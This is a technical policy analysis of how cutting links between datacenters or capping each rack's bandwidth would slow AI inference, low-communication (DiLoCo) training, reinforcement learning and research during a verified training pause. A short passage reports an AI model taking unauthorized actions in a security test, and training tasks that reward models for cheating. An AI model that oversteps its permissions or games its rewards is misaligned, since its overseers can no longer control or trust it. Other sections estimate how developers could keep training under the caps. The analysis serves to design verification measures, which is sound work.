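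The design also sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it harder for pods to cooperate on training. This conflicts with keeping a conversation in one rack, because each time the coding agent receives a test result, a new pod would probably have to read the entire conversation. The median coding step would then require reading about 60 times as many tokens.

At Lucid's estimated reading speed of 450,000 tokens per second, a rack could read about seven median-length conversations in full each second, or just the new tokens of about 400. The real difference would be smaller, because a rack that keeps its KV caches would spend much of its time writing answers. The difference could still make agents far more expensive to run. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research and suggests letting an overloaded pod briefly stop accepting requests. Random routing would work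 much better for short questions than for coding agents, and a voluntary pause probably wouldn't need it.

### Images, video and larger models

The total volume of text is growing fast but is still small compared with what modern networks can carry. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. At four bytes per token, that averages about 5 gigabytes per second across the company, a tenth of the capacity of one 400-gigabit link. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an October statement by Google's chief executive that its model APIs, the interfaces through which software uses its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 2 gigabytes per second.

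Growth this fast can still make the tightest caps too low. With the newer monthly figure and the same number of chips, the estimate of 20 kilobytes per second per rack in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would rise to about 130, above the essay's proposed cap of 100. The true average is lower because Google has added chips since then.

Images use up more of a bandwidth cap than text does. Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. If a screenshot takes up half a megabyte and an agent sends one every five seconds, a rack capped at 10 megabytes per second can handle 100 agents. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack can work on a thousand or more conversations at once, so this cap could leave most of the rack's capacity unused. Lucid's own cap would allow 1,250 such agents. Compressing the screenshots more heavily would let a rack handle more agents under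 either cap.

Generating video needs less bandwidth than generating images, but models that take live video as input would be harder to accommodate. An ordinary high-definition stream uses about 5 megabits per second, so 16 streams would fill a cap of 10 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart suggested a separate cap for incoming data, which could be set higher for racks running these models, but incoming data can also help training.

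Racks are getting larger. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 chips and 20.7 terabytes of its fastest memory. A model with 6 trillion weights, Lucid's estimate for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, takes up 6 terabytes at one byte per weight, which leaves more than twice that for conversations. Older equipment is harder to cap because a server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes. Even a trillion-weight model needs at least two of these servers, so a cap would have to apply to a group of servers instead of each one. NVIDIA lists the NVL72's full network connection at 32.4 terabytes per second counting both directions, more than a million times as fast as a cap of 10 megabytes per second.

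Some new inference hardware depends on fast links between racks even when the model fits in one. NVIDIA now sells a rack of 256 Groq chips designed to generate tokens quickly, and says these racks are in full production. The Groq rack works with a Vera Rubin rack over Ethernet "at every layer of the AI model on every token", an NVIDIA executive said in CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. A cap on traffic between the two racks would make this arrangement useless. The operator could use the Vera Rubin rack alone and accept slower answers, or the agreement could treat the pair as one pod and cap only the traffic that leaves it.

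NVIDIA also sells storage racks that hold KV caches for other racks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, NVIDIA claims these racks can increase the number of tokens a system handles by up to five times. That is a vendor's best case, but operators would want to keep these racks inside the pod too.

### The six sites after a cut

The table applies these estimates to the six-site developer and its trillion-weight model. The stricter version caps each rack at 10 megabytes per second. "Measured" refers to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-chip tests.

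| Service | Links between sites cut | Backend also removed and racks capped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Unchanged | Unchanged once each conversation stays in one rack | Text traffic measured; software change only proposed |
| Coding agents | Unchanged | Slower when a conversation changes racks | Calculated from measured reading times |
| Web searches and code run by agents | Unchanged | Unchanged if the tools run outside the racks | Lucid's version is only a design |
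| Image generation | Unchanged | Slower on busy racks without a higher cap | Traffic measured |
| Agents that read screenshots or live video | Unchanged | Slower without a higher cap | Calculated |
| Requests split between two sites | Stop; one site must do both stages | Stop; one rack must do both stages | Calculated |
| Saving data to a database at another site | Stops unless that link stays open | Stops unless that link stays open | Inferred from OpenAI's description |
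| Moving users away from a failed site | Unchanged if the other sites have room | Slower unless spare racks already hold the model | Calculated |
| Restarting a rack | Unchanged | Slower: 28 hours, or under a minute of transfer through a fast one-way channel | Loading spike measured; channel only designed |
| Delivering a new model to every site | Slower: a day or two by courier | Slower still, because racks must also load it | Calculated |
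| Models whose copies span several racks | Unchanged | Stop unless those racks form one pod | Calculated |

A developer could test much of this before any agreement exists. It could cap a few dozen racks at one site, send them a small share of real requests and compare their speed and cost with those of ordinary racks. Practicing the cut between sites would take more care, but Facebook's "storm" drills show that a large company can rehearse such failures while people are using its services.

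## How much distributed and federated training could continue

If the links between datacenters were cut, a developer could probably still use low-communication training to train one model at several sites, as long as each site kept an internet connection of a few gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights this way in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A trillion-weight model is more than 80 times larger, and nobody has published a test at that size. The traffic such a run would need is simple to calculate, but the quality of the finished model is much harder to predict.

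### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, the method in the four-chip test, is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. With six sites, one round goes like this:

1. All six sites start with identical weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others. Inside the site, training works in the ordinary way and uses the backend network at full speed.
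3. Each site subtracts the starting weights from its new weights. The result is its update, which contains one number per weight.
4. The sites average their updates.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights. This is the outer step, and it makes the six copies identical again.

If u₁ to u₆ are the six updates, the simplest form of the outer step is:

new shared weights = old shared weights + α × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₆) / 6

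Here α sets the size of the outer step. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the six copies. DiLoCo gets better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier outer steps into the current one.

The sites only need each other in step 4, so the average traffic at each site, in each direction, is roughly:

average traffic = update size / time between exchanges

With DiLoCo, an update for a trillion-weight model is 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, they do so every 5,000 seconds, which averages 200 megabytes (1.6 gigabits) per second. Ordinary training would send two bytes per weight at every step, or 200 gigabytes per second, which is a thousand times as much.

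Between exchanges, each site's copy of the model drifts away from the others, and the average of their updates becomes a worse approximation of what ordinary training would have done. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Results get worse with more participants or longer gaps between exchanges.

### Federated learning and split models

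DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, in which each participant keeps its data and shares only updates to a common model. The participants might be phones, or hospitals that can't send their patients' records elsewhere. If DiLoCo's outer step used plain averaging instead of momentum, it would be the same as in the classic federated algorithm. But a company with six sites can copy its training data to all of them, and would use DiLoCo because it lacks bandwidth after a cut. Federated projects often pick a few participants for each round from a large pool, while every DiLoCo site normally takes part in every round.

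Most federated learning would continue under any version of the cut because the models are small. If ten hospitals train a model with 100 million weights to read scans, each update is about 100 megabytes, which takes ten seconds to send at 10 megabytes per second. There is no reason for a pause on frontier training to stop such training.

DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a complete copy of the model. Another approach splits a single copy, so that each participant holds only some of the layers. The participants must pass intermediate results for every token forward through the model and back. Traffic therefore grows with the number of tokens they process, and there are no long quiet periods between exchanges.

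*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest public run of this type, which trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used 330 machines on ordinary internet connections, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that larger models suit this approach better because the computation per token grows faster than the data participants must pass on.

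A developer with six large sites wouldn't need to divide a trillion-weight model between them, because even the smallest site, with 1,500 racks, has enough memory for over a thousand copies. The developer would need to divide the model if a cap isolated each rack and the model were too big for one rack.

### What the experiments found

| Run | Weights | Groups training separately | Steps between exchanges | Quality |
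|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Slightly better than ordinary training |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Same as ordinary training |
| DiLoCo scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Loss 0.29% worse |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | No controlled comparison |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | Close to older models of similar size |
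| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | Same as ordinary training |

In the original DiLoCo test, eight groups of chips exchanged updates 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The resulting model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computation. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

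In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues then removed much of the time spent waiting for data. Their version sends one part of the model at a time, at only four bits per weight, and keeps training while the data is in transit. For a model with a billion weights, it exchanged 11 terabytes instead of the 4,418 needed for ordinary training, and reached the same final loss (prediction error). They estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, this run would take about 9 hours and ordinary training about 1,100.

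DiLoCo also seems to compare better with ordinary training as models get larger. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo with two groups did slightly better than ordinary training. If this trend continues, a frontier developer would lose less by switching to DiLoCo than experiments on small models suggest.

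They also simulated the bandwidth that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need to keep its chips computing half the time. Ordinary training needs 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needs 1.7. The traffic formula gives almost the same answer for DiLoCo. At two bytes per weight, each update is 1.34 terabytes, and sending one every 6,000 seconds (300 steps of 20 seconds each) averages 1.8 gigabits per second.

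The first large run over real internet connections was INTELLECT-1, by the company Prime Intellect. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes using up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s and a connection of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Each server trained on its own for about 38 minutes, then spent between one and seven minutes exchanging updates with the others. The servers were computing 83% of the time when spread across continents and 96% when all of them were in the United States. This is good evidence that the networking works, but weaker evidence about the model's quality, since nobody trained the same model in a single datacenter for comparison.

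Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model seven times larger in *Covenant-72B*. They let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips join, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Each participant sent only the largest 1 in 64 values of its update, using two bits for each value plus a label for its position, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made an update 146 times smaller than it would be at four bytes per weight. The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

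The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. But it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models had different data and training recipes. Llama 2 had almost twice as much data. Progress stalled late in the run until the team reduced the size of the outer step. A developer that switches a much larger model to this kind of training might need time to find the right settings.

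The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At the stated limit of 110 megabits per second, sending a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take almost two and a half minutes. Receiving the other 19 updates at the stated 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The participants probably had faster connections, or the limits applied to each chip. Covenant-72B is therefore better evidence that training works over connections of a few gigabits per second than over connections of a few hundred megabits.

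Google DeepMind's newest method is the most relevant to a company with several large sites. In older versions of DiLoCo, a slow or disconnected site could hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this dependence. A central program running on ordinary processors collects one part of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready, combines the results and sends them back. A site that loses contact can rejoin later.

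One test of this method used a model with 5 billion weights and simulated the hardware failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips. With eight groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% in ordinary training, and the two models got nearly the same scores. In comparisons without failures, quality matched ordinary training up to 9 billion weights. Another test imitated a daily cycle in which more chips are free at some hours. Going from 4 groups to 16 during those hours shortened the run by 38%. A company that keeps serving users after the links are cut might have such a cycle.

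Douillard reports that the 12-billion-weight run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have been over the same connections. In Google DeepMind's tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

### The six sites at different bandwidths

The six-site developer has 2 million H100-equivalents and wants to train a trillion-weight model. The run would take 90 days with perfect links, or 300 days at the largest site alone. Suppose it switches to DiLoCo with a 1-terabyte update every 500 steps, and each site handles data in proportion to its size.

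The developer would need some extra training to make up for the loss of quality. Using the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so reaching the same quality takes 1.5 times as much. On the same trend, six groups would need about 1.4 times as much, which would make the run 126 days even if exchanges took no time. This figure is rough because the measurements came from small models with exchanges every 30 steps. Longer gaps between exchanges could reduce quality more, but larger models seem to lose less.

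| Bandwidth for training at each site | Time to send one update | Length of run if training waits for exchanges | Length of run if training continues during exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 127 days | 126 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 146 days | 126 days |
| 5 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 166 days | 126 days |
| 2 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 227 days | 126 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 328 days | 202 days |
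| 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed | 37 hours | 9.5 years | 9.2 years |
| None | Never | 300 days, at the largest site alone | 300 days, at the largest site alone |

Joint training is worthwhile only if it takes less than the 300 days that the largest site would need alone. With these settings, DiLoCo requires about 1.2 gigabits per second to achieve that if training waits for the exchanges, or about 0.7 if training continues during them. Ordinary training would require almost 700 gigabits per second, several hundred times as much.

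A cut that leaves 2 gigabits per second between the sites makes the run 1.4 to 2.5 times as long, while a perfect cut makes it 3.3 times as long.

A limit of 0.7 gigabits per second wouldn't be safe, because better compression would reduce the bandwidth that joint training needs. Covenant-72B's compression would shrink the update from 1 terabyte to about 27 gigabytes. If that compression worked with exchanges every 500 steps, which nobody has shown, joint training could be worthwhile at around 100 megabits per second. A limit on traffic between the sites should therefore probably be in the tens of megabits per second. Serving users takes far more bandwidth than that, so the limit would have to apply by destination or by rack.

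The physical part of the cut also has to be nearly complete. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo over long-distance fiber and calculated that a single wavelength of light could carry 158 billion update values per second over 1,000 kilometers, at five bits each. At that rate, a trillion-weight update would take about six seconds. Fibers usually carry many wavelengths, but turning off all but one would barely affect the run.

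Occasionally interrupting the links wouldn't do much either. In one of Reddy's tests, when a language model with 70 million weights missed 20% of its exchanges, its loss rose by only about 2%. Newer methods are designed to tolerate even more disruption. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, replaces exact averaging of all copies with approximate averaging that keeps the copies reasonably close.

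### Why slowdown estimates for capped racks differ

When the cap applies to each rack, the estimated slowdown depends heavily on which published assumptions are used. One estimate is that training a trillion-weight model would be about 10 times slower under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. Lucid Computing estimates a slowdown of at least 350 times, even with a cap more than 12 times looser, mainly because its model has 60 trillion weights and doesn't fit in one pod.

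The estimate of 10 times scales up Covenant-72B's settings:

1. At four bytes per weight, the update is 4 terabytes. Compressing it by a factor of 146 leaves 27 gigabytes.
2. Sending 27 gigabytes at 10 megabytes per second takes about 46 minutes.
3. Racks exchange updates every 30 steps. At ten seconds per step, that is five minutes of training.
4. Each round takes 51 minutes instead of five, so the run takes about 10 times as long.

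This assumes that each rack can hold a complete copy of the model and the other numbers that training needs. A current rack has 30.5 terabytes of memory, including 13.5 terabytes of the fastest kind, so a trillion-weight model should fit.

The slowdown depends heavily on how long the racks can go between exchanges. If they could wait 500 steps, as in the original DiLoCo test, it would be only about 1.5 times. But the calculation counts only what a rack sends, and Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded everyone else's updates. If 20 racks did the same, each exchange would take over 14 hours and the slowdown would be about 175 times. More efficient ways to combine updates exist, but nobody has tested them with thousands of racks and a cap this tight.

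Lucid's calculation starts from memory. It assumes that training needs 8 bytes per weight, which is on the low side, so a 60-trillion-weight model needs 480 terabytes. One copy then has to span at least 16 pods, even if training uses all of each pod's fast memory. DiLoCo saves traffic between copies, but here the traffic within each copy also has to pass through the caps. The main steps are:

1. Without a cap, each pod could train on about 12,000 tokens per second.
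2. Each token has to pass through all 16 pods and back, which means crossing between pods 30 times.
3. Each crossing carries about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results, or 8 with fourfold compression.
4. Lucid's router sends data to pods at random, and only about one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that comes next. On average, the developer has to send everything 16 times.
5. Each token therefore uses about 3.9 megabytes of capped bandwidth (30 × 8 kilobytes × 16). At 125 megabytes per second, a pod can handle about 32 tokens per second.

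Dividing 12,000 by 32 gives about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350. Both methods can be applied to the same caps:

| Cap on each rack or pod | Slowdown for 1 trillion weights, one copy per rack | Slowdown for 60 trillion weights, one copy over 16 pods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 MB/s | 730 | 370,000 |
| 1 MB/s | 92 | 46,000 |
| 10 MB/s | 10 | 4,600 |
| 125 MB/s | 1.7 | 370 |

At the same cap, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200. Lucid's cap would barely slow a trillion-weight run, and a cap of 10 megabytes per second would make a 60-trillion-weight run infeasible. Before choosing a cap, a verifier therefore has to decide which models the agreement should stop.

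By Lucid's memory figures, one pod could train a model with up to about 3.8 trillion weights, so models of that size are closer to the first column. This gap is serious because a developer can make a model more capable without making it larger, for example by training it longer or with better methods.

Lucid chose several assumptions that favor the developer, ignoring hardware failures, the time pods spend waiting for each other, and the overhead of exchanging updates between copies. Its central estimates for DiLoCo-style training are higher, at 1,500 to 8,000 times. But the true slowdown could be much smaller than 350 times if either of two other assumptions is wrong. The first is that random routing works, which accounts for a factor of 16. Lucid puts the slowdown as low as 25 times if that safeguard fails. The second is that developers can't compress intermediate results much more than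 fourfold. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has compressed them by up to 100 times in a model with 8 billion weights. If that much compression worked in a model with 60 trillion weights, Lucid's formula would give a slowdown of about 15 times.

Like Lucid's cap, the estimate comes from an AI research tool's analysis of an untested design, and Lucid sells verification technology. The arithmetic is easy to check and correct, but 350 is better read as the result of one set of assumptions than as a guaranteed minimum.

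Scher and Thiergart's cap of 0.125 megabytes per second left room for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic compared with ordinary training. Covenant-72B achieved a reduction of about 2,200-fold by compressing its traffic and communicating only once every 30 steps. That is within their margin, but much closer to its limit than the methods they could cite at the time.

### Quality with thousands of participants

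Published experiments in distributed training are far smaller than frontier training runs. The largest controlled comparison with ordinary training used a model with 10 billion weights and four groups. The largest distributed run of any kind used a model with 72 billion weights and about 20 participants. If an agreement capped the network bandwidth of every rack at the six sites, the developer would be training around 20,000 copies of its model, one on each rack.

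Extrapolating from results for one to eight groups, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation to reach the same quality. Combined with the 10-times estimate, that would make training about 60 times slower. The true figure could be very different, because the extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls naive, goes from eight groups to 10,000.

One reason to expect trouble with training across many racks is the amount of data processed per step. In Covenant-72B, 20 participants together processed about 8 million tokens per step. At the same rate per participant, 20,000 racks would process about 8 billion. Averaging over more data makes each step more accurate, but past a certain point the extra accuracy hardly helps. In the 2023 DiLoCo test, going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

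Short tests can also be misleading. Reddy trained a tiny model with 22,000 weights and sent its updates at four bits per value. After 40 rounds its loss was only 1.8% worse than with a perfect link, but after 640 rounds it was 86% worse, because the copies of the model had slowly drifted apart. A simple correction fixed this. A frontier run could have similar problems that appear only after weeks of training, and they might be just as easy to fix.

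Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that networks of volunteers and small companies will gather enough chips to do it this decade. These networks' largest runs in 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models, and Covenant-72B is in the same range. A company that owns six large sites already has enough chips.

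Large companies may know more about distributed training than they have published, but they have had less reason to try it at full scale because they could build larger sites instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Cutting the links would give developers a strong reason to make low-communication training work.

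The number of participants matters much less for a cut between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across a few of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. Six big sites fall into the first category, and researchers have already tested DiLoCo many times with four to eight groups. The main open question is whether the results hold for models about a hundred times larger. With a cap on every rack, joint training would involve a much larger model and about 300 times the 64 separate copies used in the 2023 DiLoCo test. The effect is therefore harder to predict, but probably much greater.

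## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and AI research after a cut

A cut slows pretraining more than any other part of AI development, but pretraining seems to use only a small share of developers' computing power. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which usually fit inside one site, and to reinforcement learning (RL), which consists mostly of inference. Models that keep running can also write code and plan experiments. A good deal of AI progress could therefore continue during a pause on large pretraining runs.

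### How developers divide their computing power

Developers rarely publish how they use their chips, so the best figures come from what they spend. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models, and with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. A final run here means all the training that produced a released model, including pretraining and RL.

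| Company and period | Share of compute spending on research and training | Share on serving users | Final runs as a share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third | Unknown |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

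Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports, so they are somewhat speculative. The 2026 figures come from the company's IPO filing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in those six months, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI's split in 2025 was closer to even.

Multiplying the columns puts final runs at about 7% of all compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. The rest of the research budget paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These percentages understate final runs' share of the actual computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without that model, final runs would be about 12% of MiniMax's research and training budget.

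It's harder to say how a final run divides between pretraining and RL. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL took about as much computing power as pretraining. DeepSeek said that all the training after pretraining for its V3.2 model took a little over 10% as much computing power as pretraining did. The ratio at the largest developers in 2026 could be anywhere in that range, or above it.

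Blocking the final training run would delay a large model even if the run took only a tenth of the developer's budget. Experiments show a developer what would work in a large model, but the model doesn't exist until someone does the final run. Blocking the run would also free that tenth for other work. If OpenAI had moved all the money for its 2024 final runs into its other research, spending on that research would have grown by about 11%, compared with 29% at MiniMax.

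A developer can release a better model without a larger training run. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier the same year. Epoch expected the growth to resume, so the drop is weak evidence that pretraining has stopped mattering.

### Why RL needs fewer fast links

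One round of RL goes roughly like this:

1. Many copies of the model, all with the same weights, attempt a set of tasks. An attempt might be a mathematical proof or an hour of work on a piece of software.
2. A grader, which may be another model or an ordinary program, scores each attempt.
3. A group of tightly linked chips reads the attempts and scores, calculates a gradient and adjusts the weights.
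4. The copies receive the new weights and start on more tasks.

The first step is ordinary inference, and it usually takes most of the computation. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, whereas in the third step the chips can process all the tokens of an attempt at once. Only the third step needs the constant pooling that makes pretraining so dependent on the backend network.

If our six-site developer collects 10,000 attempts per round, each 20,000 tokens long, the text takes up 400 megabytes at two bytes per token. Training software usually also records the probability the model assigned to each token, which might add 800 megabytes. The total is about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for a single update of a trillion-weight model.

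The new weights are the largest transfer. Each site needs 67 minutes at 2 gigabits per second to receive the full terabyte, and only then can its copies of the model use the latest version. But the weights travel only one way, and the copies can keep working with slightly old weights until the transfer finishes.

### RL over separate sites

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tested this arrangement in 2025 on INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors' machines generated the attempts, and a central cluster calculated the updates. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as calculating the updates. Each new set of weights was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to send out, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. The contributors' machines kept generating attempts during these transfers.

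INTELLECT-2 did only slightly better on mathematics and coding problems than the model it started from, partly because that model had already been through a lot of RL. Nobody repeated the run in a single datacenter for comparison. The run is good evidence that RL can work over ordinary internet connections, but INTELLECT-2 was about a thirtieth of the size of our developer's model. At INTELLECT-2's transfer speed, a terabyte would take almost four hours to deliver.

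If the 4.5-to-1 ratio held for the six-site developer, an RL run that used all 2 million H100-equivalents would need about 364,000 of them for updates. The largest site, which has 600,000, could calculate all the updates while the other five generated attempts. Losing the private links would therefore barely slow the run, as long as a connection of a few gigabits per second remained. The slowdown bound of 3.3 assumes that only the largest site can contribute, so it would apply only if no data could pass between the sites.

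A tight limit between sites would make more difference. At 50 megabits per second, about the level that low-communication pretraining seems to call for, each site would wait 44 hours for new weights. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that developers currently update the model every few minutes during RL, but that updates are becoming less frequent because longer tasks make each attempt take more time. A model that spends a day on each task loses much less by waiting two days for new weights than one that spends five minutes.

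A cap of 10 megabytes per second on every rack would greatly slow full-weight RL as developers do it now. A full set of weights would take 28 hours to reach each rack, so if a run needed 1,000 rounds and waited for every delivery, the deliveries alone would take more than three years. Calculating the updates would also be slow if the work spanned more than one rack.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the weights

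Developers often adapt a finished model by training only a small number of added weights. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to some of the large tables of numbers inside the model. If one such table, W, has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the corrected version is:

W + B × A

Here B has 10,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 10,000 columns. The software trains only B and A. With r set to 16, they contain 320,000 numbers in total, about 300 times fewer than the 100 million in W. The chips pool gradients only for the numbers they are training, so the traffic shrinks by the same factor. For a trillion-weight model, an update would be about 3 gigabytes instead of 1,000.

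The saving can be much larger. When Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA in 2021, they adapted GPT-3 by training about a ten-thousandth as many weights as the model contains. The result took up 35 megabytes to store instead of 350 gigabytes.

LoRA isn't a substitute for pretraining, because the small correction it trains can hold only a limited amount of information. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found that it fell behind full training when the dataset was too large for the number of weights being trained. But for RL it did as well as full training on the mathematics problems they tried, even with r set to 1. They argue that a score at the end of a long attempt contains very little information, so the model needs few trainable weights to learn from it. The models had around 8 billion weights, and it isn't clear that the result holds for months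 of RL on a frontier model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits suit full-weight pretraining but might not stop reinforcement learning or LoRA fine-tuning, which is a weakness in any rule that tries to stop training by counting bytes. They list both among the cases to examine next.

### Would limits on communication slow RL at all?

RL is also the stage of training that alarmed developers most in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies traced part of the problem to the practice tasks they used in RL, which can reward a model for cheating. A cut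 that stopped pretraining but not RL would miss the stage that helped produce this behavior.

Clymer gives the most pessimistic published assessment. He argues that limits on communication alone would hardly slow training, particularly RL, because any limit loose enough for inference also allows most of the work that RL requires. A developer determined to cheat could probably keep much of its RL going. Clymer's essay is about limits on individual racks, but the objection applies even more strongly to a cut between sites, because a large site can do every step of RL itself without breaking any rule about links.

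Verifiers could respond by checking what the chips compute as well as what they send. They could rerun a sample of the declared work, have the chips' memory wiped regularly, or confirm that the declared inference uses more than 95% of the chips' computing capacity, which would leave little for anything else. Clymer thinks that any one of these measures, done accurately enough, would probably make training impractical with current algorithms, and that developers would then need at least a year to find new ones.

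When the essay came out, nobody had demonstrated checks that accurate, and it left open whether anyone could build them quickly. After more thought and conversations, Clymer added a note saying such checks were feasible at short notice and predicting prototypes of some within a few months. The original analysis took about a week, so the pessimism about bandwidth limits and the estimate of a year are informed guesses.

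The objection matters most between rivals who expect each other to cheat. Companies that want to pause can agree to stop RL without cutting network links, as Anthropic and OpenAI each did, but neither could prove to the other that it had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

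The parties to an agreement also have to decide how much RL and fine-tuning to stop. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records uses some of the same methods as a frontier developer, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. The simplest rule would let customers fine-tune on a limited number of declared chips and require proof that the rest are doing inference.

### Experiments and algorithm design

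Research is the largest item in the budgets of the companies that Denain and Wu studied. Cutting the links between sites would barely affect it, because even the biggest experiments normally use fewer chips than a final run, and many are far smaller. A cap on every rack would stop the big experiments, but each rack could still be used to train whatever fits inside it.

Clymer's essay suggests that a rack of about 100 chips could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, every few hours. That looks much too fast. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, 100 of them would need about three months. In five hours they could train a model with roughly 2.5 billion weights, given the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens of data per weight.

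Models of this size are still useful for research. If the six-site developer used half of its 20,000 racks only for such runs, it could finish about 48,000 a day, and only the results would have to leave each rack. Much of the DiLoCo scaling study used models no larger than this, so developers could still do plenty of research on how to train under a cap on racks.

A method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, so developers run larger tests, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", before they commit to a final run. Under a cap on every rack, these tests would take far longer, and a backlog of promising ideas would build up. After a cut between sites, a developer could still run these tests at any large site.

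AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Models write code and choose the next experiment through ordinary inference, so any cut that leaves coding assistants working for customers also leaves them working for AI researchers.

Developers intend to go much further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would improve their own successors. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A filing like this is strong evidence of what a company is trying to do, but weaker evidence of how close it is to succeeding, since investors like to hear about growth.

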